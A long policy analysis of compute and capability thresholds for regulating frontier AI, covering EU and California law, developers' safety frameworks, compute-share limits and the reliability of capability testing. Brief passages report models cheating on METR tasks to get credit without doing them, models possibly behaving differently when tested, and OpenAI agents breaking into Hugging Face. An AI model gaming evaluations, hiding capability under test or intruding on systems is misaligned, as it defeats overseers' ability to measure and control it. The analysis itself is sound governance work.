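A compute threshold can become too high or too low over time. Better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous ability with fewer operations, so a regulator who wants to keep catching that ability has to lower the threshold. The leading companies' training runs also keep growing, so a regulator who wants to cover only those companies has to raise it. If efficiency grows threefold a year and training runs grow fourfold, the ratio between the two thresholds grows twelvefold each year.

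Suppose two regulators both start with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. One adjusts it to track a fixed level of capability, and the other adjusts it to track the compute used by the leading developers. A year later, the first regulator's threshold is 3.3×10^25 FLOP and the second's is 4×10^26 FLOP. The hypothetical developer, whose successor model uses 6×10^25 FLOP, has to report to the first regulator, and so do companies much smaller than the leaders. None of them has to report to the second regulator, although any of them could now build a model as capable as those it covered a year earlier.

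### Revision by an authority

The European Commission can amend the EU's 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Kumar and Manning note that the Commission's AI Office can raise or lower the figure.

Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that by three more. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability 3-fold each year, they cut it 1.7-fold in six months, which a regulator could allow for in advance. Most of the delay comes before the Commission adopts a delegated act. The AI Act's threshold dates from 2024, and Bertuzzi reported that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing it. At the same 3-fold rate, the compute needed would have fallen about 16-fold in the two and a half years after the EU adopted the Act.

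California's procedure is slower because a new threshold requires a new statute. The California Department of Technology can only recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53, which it must do by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It accepted comments until 1 June 2026 and proposed no new threshold when it asked for them. Its yearly report replaced the attorney general's power to adjust the law's scope, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

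California statutes normally take effect in the January after they pass. If legislators acted on the first report during 2027, the new threshold would apply from January 2028, 19 months after the department stopped taking comments. A threshold that was right in June 2026 would be nearly six times too high by then if algorithms improved 3× a year, and 17 times too high at 6×.

SB 53 calls for a definition that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", so the compute threshold is likely to rise as training runs grow. The department must also weigh other criteria, such as simplicity and outside verification, which an operation count meets better than a capability test does.

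California's vetoed SB 1047 would have been quicker, because it would have had a state agency update the definition by regulation every year, subject to a board's approval. But under one version of the bill, if the agency missed its first deadline, the old definition would have stayed in force until the agency acted. Under such a default, the threshold becomes outdated if understaffing or political pressure keeps the agency from acting.

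### A lower threshold for large developers only

The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), published in June and written mainly for the US federal government, proposed cutting the compute threshold tenfold, to 10^25 FLOP. It would cover developers that train models with more compute than this and also pass one of two size tests: annual AI revenue above $500 million, or annual spending on AI research and development above $1 billion. They would have to test their models, publish the results and hire independent evaluators.

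The lower compute threshold alone would cover many more models. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026, 77 models exceed 10^25 FLOP and 24 exceed 10^26. The revenue and spending tests are meant to exclude smaller developers.

Cutting the threshold tenfold offsets about 25 months of erosion at 3× a year, but the American threshold of 10^26 was already 38 months old in December 2026. At that rate, if the aim was to catch what 10^26 would have caught in 2023, 10^25 would be three times too high on the day it took effect. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that lawmakers might later add a capability threshold. Its proposal still relies on officials to keep the number current, through an agency review of the criteria at least once a year.

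The exemption is also a weakness. At the compute price used earlier, the hypothetical successor costs about $42 million to train. A start-up with no revenue and a $900 million research budget could pay for about twenty such runs and still be exempt. Such companies may be rare, but a well-funded newcomer could plausibly develop a dangerous model.

Anthropic's exemption would spare newcomers and leave the duties to Anthropic and its largest rivals. This counts against the suspicion people may have that a large company drafting rules for its industry is protecting itself from competitors. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that the proposal would apply directly to Anthropic's own business, and that the company has used this position before to set itself apart from competitors that lobby against oversight.

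Some parts of the framework would still favor incumbents. A rival that grows past $500 million in AI revenue would have to build a compliance system that Anthropic already mostly has. The framework also proposes official channels for large developers to report attempts to distil their models without permission. There are good security reasons for such reporting, but it would also protect the leaders' commercial position, because distillation is one of the cheapest ways for a smaller company to catch up.

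Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, raises the more basic objection that no law or proposal so far requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Anthropic's framework does describe one possible approach in which an agency could seek to block further releases after an assessment found a significant catastrophic risk, but the company doesn't recommend it outright. If the duties are too weak, lowering the threshold only extends them to more companies.

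### A threshold that falls on a schedule

Lawmakers could write the threshold's decline into the law instead of waiting for an agency to lower it. SB 1047 did something similar for its cost test, which would have risen with inflation every year. Governments already publish inflation figures, but no statistics office publishes the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, so legislators would have to predict it.

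Suppose a law sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP on 1 January 2027 and divides it by three over each following year. The table compares this schedule with the compute a developer would need to reach the capability that required 10^26 FLOP at the start, both if the law's assumed rate is right and if it is wrong by a factor of two.

| Years after the start | Scheduled threshold | Needed if efficiency grows 3× a year | Needed at 6× | Needed at 1.5× |
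|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3×10^25 | 3.3×10^25 | 1.7×10^25 | 6.7×10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 | 4.4×10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^24 | 3.7×10^24 | 4.6×10^23 | 3.0×10^25 |

If a law lowers its threshold on the assumption that algorithms improve 3× a year, and the true rate is twice or half that, the error doubles every year. After three years the threshold is eight times too high if algorithms improve at 6× a year, and eight times too low if they improve at 1.5×. A mistake of this size is quite likely, since published estimates run from below 3× to 60×. Overestimating the halving time by a factor of two would be worse. If the compute needed halves every four months and the law assumes about eight, efficiency grows 8× a year and the threshold is about 19 times too high after three years.

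Even so, if algorithms improve at 6× a year, a schedule whose yearly rate is wrong by a factor of two is better than a fixed threshold, which would be 216 times too high after three years. If they improve at 1.5× a year, the fixed threshold would be only about three times too high by then, and the schedule would do more harm by covering harmless models. If an agency corrected the threshold every two years, a factor-of-two error in the yearly rate would never make it wrong by more than a factor of four.

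A developer can also plan around a published schedule. The threshold would drop below the hypothetical successor's 6×10^25 FLOP in mid-June 2027. If the successor's 100-day training run began in April, its total compute would be below the threshold on the start date and above it on the end date, so the law has to specify which date counts. If the start date counts, developers have a reason to begin runs early, perhaps before their safety preparations are complete.

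By 2030 the schedule would cover runs that almost any technology company could afford. At the 2024 compute price used earlier, 3.7×10^24 FLOP would cost about $2.6 million. If the compute a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, as in the estimate Heim and Koessler cite, the cost would fall to about $360,000 by 2030. Requiring a short notice for a run of that size might still be reasonable, but requiring developers to wait for permission would place much of the industry under licence.

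### A threshold tied to the largest run

A relative threshold rises with the compute used to train the largest models. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator identifies the largest existing model, and for the next three months, any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute has to meet extra reporting requirements. Their forecast suggests that this would keep the regulator's workload steady. They give cumulative totals for fixed thresholds and yearly totals for relative ones, so the table shows the fixed totals as new models per year, calculated from the differences between successive median forecasts.

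| New models each year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| At least a tenth of the largest model's compute | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The forecast projects that the world's total AI compute will grow about 4.1× a year, and assumes that developers will use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. It then divides this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. When Kumar and Manning tested the method, its ranges contained the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but the method was built on data from the same years, which weakens the test. The ranges are also wide. The 90% interval for the relative threshold in 2028 is 7 to 35 models.

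Later evidence suggests that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP is in the lower part of the forecast range. In April 2025, there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. The median forecast for the end of that year was 45 above 10^25 and seven above 10^26. That October, the Carnegie Endowment noted that only a few models exceeded 10^26, which fits the forecast range of 3 to 11. The median forecast of 24 for the end of 2026 looks high given McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's models that year stayed below 10^26, although one company's releases can't establish the worldwide count.

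The workload stays steady only if the largest training run keeps growing. Kumar and Manning put the largest model of 2024 at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, slightly smaller than the largest of 2023. The median count of models within a factor of ten of it was 31, twice as many as in later years. When the leading companies stop scaling, as OpenAI did between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, other companies catch up and the threshold covers more models.

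To set the threshold, the regulator must know the size of the largest run, which companies rarely publish. A single developer can also change everyone else's duties. If one company trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 10^26 FLOP and the rule no longer covers the invented developer's successor, even though that model hasn't changed. A very large run that produced a disappointing model would have the same effect.

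The main objection to a relative threshold is that it ignores what smaller models can do. If last year's largest models could help someone build a biological weapon, this year's smaller ones may be able to as well, and the regulator would stop checking such models just as more companies become able to train them. Defenders can reply that society may have had time to adapt. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that careful work at the frontier can give people time to develop safety practices and defences before dangerous abilities spread. This is plausible for software flaws that companies can fix within months, but much less so for biological weapons, since vaccines and detection systems take years to build.

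### Effective compute as the legal measure

Instead of lowering the threshold, lawmakers could apply the same number to effective compute, which is physical compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. In principle, this keeps the threshold at the same level of capability without a new vote, but someone has to determine the efficiency multiplier, and its value matters most for smaller developers.

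If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and the reference date is October 2023, the multiplier is about 32 or 290 at the two rates used earlier. The hypothetical successor exceeds the threshold either way. But a small company that trains a model with 2×10^24 FLOP has an effective total of 6.4×10^25 under the lower multiplier and 5.8×10^26 under the higher one, so whether the company has any duties depends on a disputed estimate.

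To audit a multiplier, testers would train one series of models with 2023 methods and another with the developer's current methods, then compare how much compute each needs to reach the same score. They would first have to agree on the score and on the size of the test models, because the measured gain depends on both. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard even for counting raw training compute.

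The testers would also need the developer's methods, which are among its most valuable secrets. An auditor bound to secrecy could still certify a figure, but rivals and the public could not check it themselves, just as they cannot check the redacted parts of METR's report on Anthropic.

A regulator could avoid the secrecy problem by publishing one average multiplier for the whole industry. But this would underestimate the effective compute of the company with the best algorithms, which is probably the company a rule about successors most needs to cover. If each company had its own multiplier, it would have a reason to choose the test that makes its methods look least impressive.

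### Revenue, spending and the share of compute

A test based on the developer's size doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed initiative, lists several such measures alongside a compute threshold of 10^26: a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million in yearly AI research spending or AI revenue, and more than 500 AI staff. Accountants and tax authorities already check figures like these.

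A company's size is a poor measure of what its models can do, and lawmakers have used it mostly to exempt smaller companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection first added a revenue test to SB 53 to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. But the California Legislature acknowledged in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

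A rule about successor models may be more useful if it covers how a company uses its chips, because a threshold for the final training run misses most of the work that goes towards making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose, and then reduce, the share of their computing used for this work, which includes training runs, algorithm experiments, data generation and any AI agents that help with these tasks.

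Each company would log every job on its chips, with its owner, the type of chip, the hours used, and the code or data involved. It would convert the hours into a common unit and classify the jobs using AI and human review. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capabilities work, and an outside auditor would check them. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities work takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing and 20% with it, and much of the difference goes to serving customers.

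Suppose the invented developer has 50,000 H100 chips, and training its successor model would take 17,500 of them (35%) for 100 days. Under a 20% limit, only 10,000 chips would be available, so training would take 175 days and leave none for other capabilities research in the meantime. The limit would slow the developer whether its progress came from bigger runs or better algorithms.

However, limiting the share of compute used for capabilities doesn't limit the amount. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% reduces capabilities compute by a factor of 3.3, but a company whose total compute grows fourfold a year would be back at the old amount in about ten months, with better algorithms. To slow the pace for longer, regulators would have to keep lowering the permitted share or limit total compute as well.

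The figures would also be hard to verify. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method isn't robust enough to confirm a slowdown. A company might do capabilities work on somebody else's chips or put it in the wrong category, and staff under pressure could do either without planning to deceive anyone. Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures. If this means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reports 20% might be using 26%, nearly a third more than the limit.

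They recommend starting with disclosure through the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires, then moving to financial reports or regulation that carries heavier penalties. False figures would then expose executives to legal liability, which should make a company check its logs more carefully. Disclosure would be useful even without a limit, because regulators know very little about how much compute goes into AI research.

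### Restricting the research

Governments could also try to slow algorithmic progress so that any threshold lasts longer. A power to cap recursive self-improvement, like the one California's advisers recommended in November 2026, would slow the part of this research that AI systems carry out. A broader version would also prohibit people from working on more efficient training methods.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that making frontier AI research a crime would cut total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a threshold that now becomes ten times too high in about two years would take about 21 years to do so. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the remaining researchers could pursue the best ideas first.

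Much of this research is very hard to detect. Scher cites a study which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 operations, for around half of the innovations used in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s can perform that many operations in under four days at 40% utilisation, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone trying to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to find.

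Applying a new training method at scale takes a large cluster, so inspectors could review the code for every big training run on monitored chips and refuse any run that used a new method. A secret research group would then have nowhere to scale up its discoveries. Inside known AI companies, software could screen code and AI conversations for forbidden research and alert a human only when it found something. Resident inspectors could also work at these companies, as they have at US nuclear power plants since 1978.

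Detecting secret projects would require older methods, mainly intelligence work and whistleblowers. American financial regulators pay informants 10–30% of the penalties they help to collect, and have paid over $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. He also proposes short-notice inspections modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, though no country has used its right to demand one under that treaty.

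These methods could suppress legitimate research or help a government persecute its critics. Scher acknowledges these dangers but leaves open which research a treaty should ban. This is a serious gap because inspectors can't enforce a ban without knowing what it covers, and techniques that make training cheaper also make medical and scientific models cheaper.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and AI systems that can do AI research would make it harder. A hidden project currently needs both chips and rare human experts, of whom he thinks there are perhaps tens of thousands, but with such systems it would need only the chips. He therefore suggests stopping developers from building them, for example by limiting code to 5% of the training data and requiring a low score on tests of AI research ability. But he concedes that testers currently cannot establish the upper limit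 of what a model can do.

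## Defining a capability threshold and testing a trained model against it

A capability threshold applies to what a model can do, regardless of how much compute its training used. Better algorithms weaken a compute threshold by letting developers reach the same abilities with less compute, but they don't weaken a capability threshold in this way. However, nobody can calculate a model's abilities from its specifications, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide which ability matters, how to test for it, and what level is too high.

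Developers have mostly accepted this difficulty in their own safety policies. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, finds that capability thresholds are the most common type. It compares them with compute, risk and outcome thresholds. Risk thresholds set the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. Aviation regulators use them and can calculate the probability from long failure records, which AI developers lack. Outcome thresholds specify a disaster and the scenarios that could lead to it, and testers check whether the model would make any of those scenarios possible. The Forum considers capability thresholds an effective compromise between compute and risk thresholds, but warns that they can miss how people use a system after release.

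### From a feared harm to a pass mark

A capability threshold combines a feared harm, the ability that would make it possible, a measurable sign of that ability, a pass mark and a consequence. Suppose a regulator fears that each new model will arrive before anyone has finished testing and securing the last. AI R&D automation could make this possible, so the regulator wants to know whether a developer's successor model can do the work of the company's researchers. It measures this by the share of week-long research tasks that the model completes without help, and sets the pass mark at half. If the successor reaches the mark, the developer may not use it to build the next model until outside reviewers have approved the safeguards.

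The weakest step is usually choosing a measurable sign of the ability. Testers prefer tasks that a program can grade, such as making a training run faster, but researchers also choose which questions to pursue and notice when a result looks wrong. A model could pass the test without changing the company's pace, or fail it and still speed the company up a good deal because the people using it would supply what it lacks. The pass mark is also partly a guess, since nobody has shown that research accelerates dangerously when a model completes half of such tasks rather than a third.

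According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company's models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from biological weapons is low. But these tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

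A regulator could instead look for a doubling in the company's rate of progress. That would be a much more direct sign of the feared harm than a test score, but it becomes visible only after AI has been speeding up research for months. By then the developer may already have trained the next model.

### How three companies define automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets a threshold for automated AI research that can be crossed in either of two ways. The first is if the company's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is if the company observes, or expects to observe, AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, with automation plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration likely.

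The doubling refers to the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. In the policy's example, a year of normal progress multiplies effective compute by 9, so a year at double speed multiplies it by 81. At the yearly growth rates assumed earlier, fourfold for compute and threefold for algorithms, algorithms would have to improve 36-fold in a year to double the rate of progress if compute still grew only fourfold.

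Anthropic revised this definition twice within five months of introducing it. Readers couldn't tell whether the February 2026 version meant faster progress or more productive researchers, so in April the company specified progress. In July it specified that AI does not cross the threshold if it greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much, because steady progress gives less reason to expect a runaway acceleration. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy's changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

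The previous version of the policy had a lower threshold, which a model crossed if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy with one that has no such threshold. Version 3.4 says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier thresholds.

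The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if the company can produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep this up for several months. A company progressing at 1.9 times its old speed would be close to Anthropic's threshold but far from OpenAI's. Some of the wording is also vague. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes the framework for not specifying how to distinguish a superhuman research scientist from today's models, which are already superhuman at narrower tasks.

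The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels, one for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and one for a model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams.

| Company | Lower threshold for AI research | Higher threshold | Effect on further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | None | Replaces all research staff, or progress doubles | Delay required only in certain competitive situations |
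| OpenAI (April 2025) | A mid-career engineer's help for every researcher | Superhuman research scientist, or progress five times as fast for months | Safeguards during development; a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Replaces any AI research team at similar cost | Stronger security; safety review tied to release and large-scale internal use |

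### What crossing the threshold does to training

Reaching Anthropic's threshold does not by itself stop training. The company plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have AI analyse the logs. It also plans to examine its models for harmful tendencies and publish risk reports with outside review. It had planned to become better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to test them, and it achieved this in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

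The policy requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it must match their precautions before continuing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. This is likely, since competitors keep their best unreleased models secret. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

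In its earlier, stricter policy, Anthropic committed "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", according to the changelog. Version 3.0 dropped this pledge in February 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

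Anthropic's reason is that a single company's pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Critics object to the broken promise as much as to the new rule. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions, and that dropping them makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. In a second post, thezvi describes the new version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

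Anthropic's argument may well be right for a company acting alone, but it doesn't apply to a law that binds all developers. Its policy says that third parties governing every relevant developer would probably implement its recommendations best. For now, California's SB 53 can hold a large developer to its own published framework, but the attorney general can enforce little of a pledge with this many conditions.

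OpenAI's framework also has an exception for competition. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework is stricter about development, requiring safeguards for a Critical model even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

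Cybersecurity was the first area where OpenAI had to apply the Critical level. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, experts disagreed about whether its models had reached it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert, who had read the same published threshold, thought Critical might require a more severe break-in, such as one that gives the attacker deep control over a computer's operating system.

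In August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. In September OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, and two days later it began a limited release. The threshold therefore delayed some training before anyone had proved that Astra met it.

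### How far one company is from its own threshold

Anthropic has published more than its competitors about how much AI contributes to its research. The company looks close to full automation on some of these figures and far from it on others.

The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) gives the share of code that Anthropic's Claude models write. The second figure in the table comes from informal polls of Anthropic staff, reported by The Indian Express, and the third comes from Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development. The last figure is METR's estimate from Anthropic's benchmark scores, and Bot Mutiny gives the estimate's range under other methods of analysis.

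| Measure | Reading in autumn 2026 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code contributions written by Claude | Over 90% | How important the code is, and who decided that it was needed |
| Staff's estimate of their own productivity | About 12 times higher with AI | Time spent waiting for experiments; the polls were also informal |
| AI research that Claude "leads" | 26% in August, under 1% in February | Any effect on speed; Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
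| Pace of progress in benchmark scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate; 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods | Work that is hard to grade |

The productivity figure is six times the benchmark figure, but both could be roughly right. Suppose half of a research project's time goes to human work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half to waiting for training runs that AI doesn't shorten. The project then takes 1/2 + 1/24, or about 54%, of the old time, so progress is only 1.8 times as fast. This calculation also assumes the staff's estimates are accurate, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

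The share of research that Claude "leads" is no easier to convert into research speed. People still supervise the work in this category, and the 26% of research it covers could be tedious work or the work that most affects progress. A rule based on this index would also let the company control how its models classify each piece of work. The share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which is still worth watching if the rating method stayed the same.

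OpenAI's main claim uses yet another measure. In *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. But Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Such an intern sounds close to the assistant in OpenAI's High threshold, but the claim doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving, so nobody can compare it with Anthropic's 1.9.

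All these figures come from the companies themselves. METR did its own analysis, but with data that Anthropic supplied.

The companies' judgements about thresholds also changed quickly. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic concluded that its models had not crossed the threshold for automated research, since it had found no sustained doubling of progress. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment that thezvi quotes, reading METR's findings and Anthropic's policy as meaning that the company had already crossed it.

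On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, in an amendment to its share prospectus quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier the company had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

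Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The difference matters to a regulator because a law based only on what testers observe in a finished model would not have applied to Anthropic in November. It would have applied if it also covered expected capabilities, but it would then have relied on a forecast by the company it regulates.

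The estimate also depended on which models it included. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included unreleased models. An outsider with access only to public models would therefore have estimated that the company was further from a threshold it was about to cross.

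### Why a test can give the wrong answer

A test shows what the testers got out of a model, which may be less than the model can do. Suppose the successor solves a typical research task in 20% of its attempts. If the test allows one attempt per task, the successor falls far short of a 50% pass mark. But if a user lets it try ten times and can recognise a correct answer, it succeeds about 89% of the time, because the chance of ten independent failures is 0.8^10, or 11%. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, unless the testers tried about as hard as the model's eventual users will.

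In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as repeated attempts and chain-of-thought prompting, though it saw little risk that it had seriously underestimated a model. Its first policy had set aside 1% of compute for elicitation. For the invented successor, 1% of the training compute is 6×10^23 FLOP, which would take the whole cluster one day. Anthropic later replaced the 1% figure with a general requirement to match the effort it expects from adversaries, since specific methods may become outdated.

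When testing a model's ability to do AI research, testers need to match the developer's own engineers, who will spend months getting the most out of the model with private tools and data. An outside tester with a few weeks probably can't do that, which is a good reason to look at the company's actual progress as well as test scores.

Test suites also become too easy. METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's table of January 2026, the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models, and it called any value above 16 hours unreliable.

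A month later, METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated by finding a way to get credit without doing the task as intended. Counting such an attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly.

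If a law set the limit at 40 hours, a normal working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be under it by the lowest value and over it by the other two. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both estimated in 2026 that time horizons double about every four months, and at that rate a 24-fold difference equals about a year and a half of progress. Writing longer tasks would help, but models improve while testers write them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure.

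Long tasks are expensive to write, so testers use few of them, and chance has a large effect on the score. Suppose the regulator sets the pass mark at 50% and gives the invented successor 20 week-long research tasks, of which it completes 9. Its score of 45% is below the mark, but the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from 26% to 66%, so the result is consistent with a true success rate well below the threshold or well above it.

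If the 20 tasks are a random sample of all such tasks, a model that can complete 60% of the full set would still score 9 or less in about one test out of eight, which is a false negative. False positives are also possible, since a model that can complete only 40% would score 10 or more in about one test out of four. Reducing the margin of error to five percentage points takes about 385 tasks. Timing one skilled person on each of those tasks once would take more than seven years of work.

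A cautious regulator could clear a model only if the whole confidence interval is below the pass mark. With 20 tasks, the regulator would clear the successor only if it completed 5 or fewer. This rule makes false negatives rare, but about seven in eight tests of the 40% model would not clear it.

METR's interval for Anthropic's acceleration, 1.5 to 2.8, has the same problem, since it leaves open whether the company has doubled its pace. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

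### Who does the testing

A developer that expects a high score to cost it money has a reason to test weakly, late or not at all. After Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) cited legal experts who said commercial demands may cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reported that Amodei promised at the listing to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety and human control. That promise goes further than the company's written policy.

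One answer is to have outsiders do the testing. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 listed two outside groups for biology and three for cybersecurity, but none for self-improvement, the risk category that concerns successor models. It was the only category without an outside evaluator. The article recommends that independent bodies decide when a company has crossed a threshold.

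METR's work at Anthropic is one example of such a check. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews, and took no payment. It also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that reviewers get a clearer picture the more access they have. Separately, Anthropic has given six outside researchers the same access as employees, according to The Korea Times.

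All of this happened by invitation. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and omits information that matters for judging the risk. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to protect its mission, can also request a review and must approve the reviewers. But NPR reports that the seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust. A law could give outsiders a right of access that doesn't depend on the company's permission.

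A developer might prefer not to find out whether its model has crossed a threshold, so a rule could require it to test. Anthropic's second policy required a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months' worth of improvements in post-training. The hypothetical successor uses twice the raw compute of its predecessor, so it would reach the fourfold mark if algorithms had also become twice as efficient. The Korea Times article suggests copying the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers to assess their controls over financial reporting and many public companies to have independent auditors verify the assessment.

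A developer can fulfil a duty to test with weak tests, however, so the burden of proof matters more. Anthropic's second policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. If a law did the same, an untested or badly tested model would count as over the threshold, and a developer would be worse off avoiding tests than running them. OpenAI treated Astra this way in August, when it acted because it could not rule out a Critical capability. This approach produces more false positives, as with the 40% model in the 20-task test.

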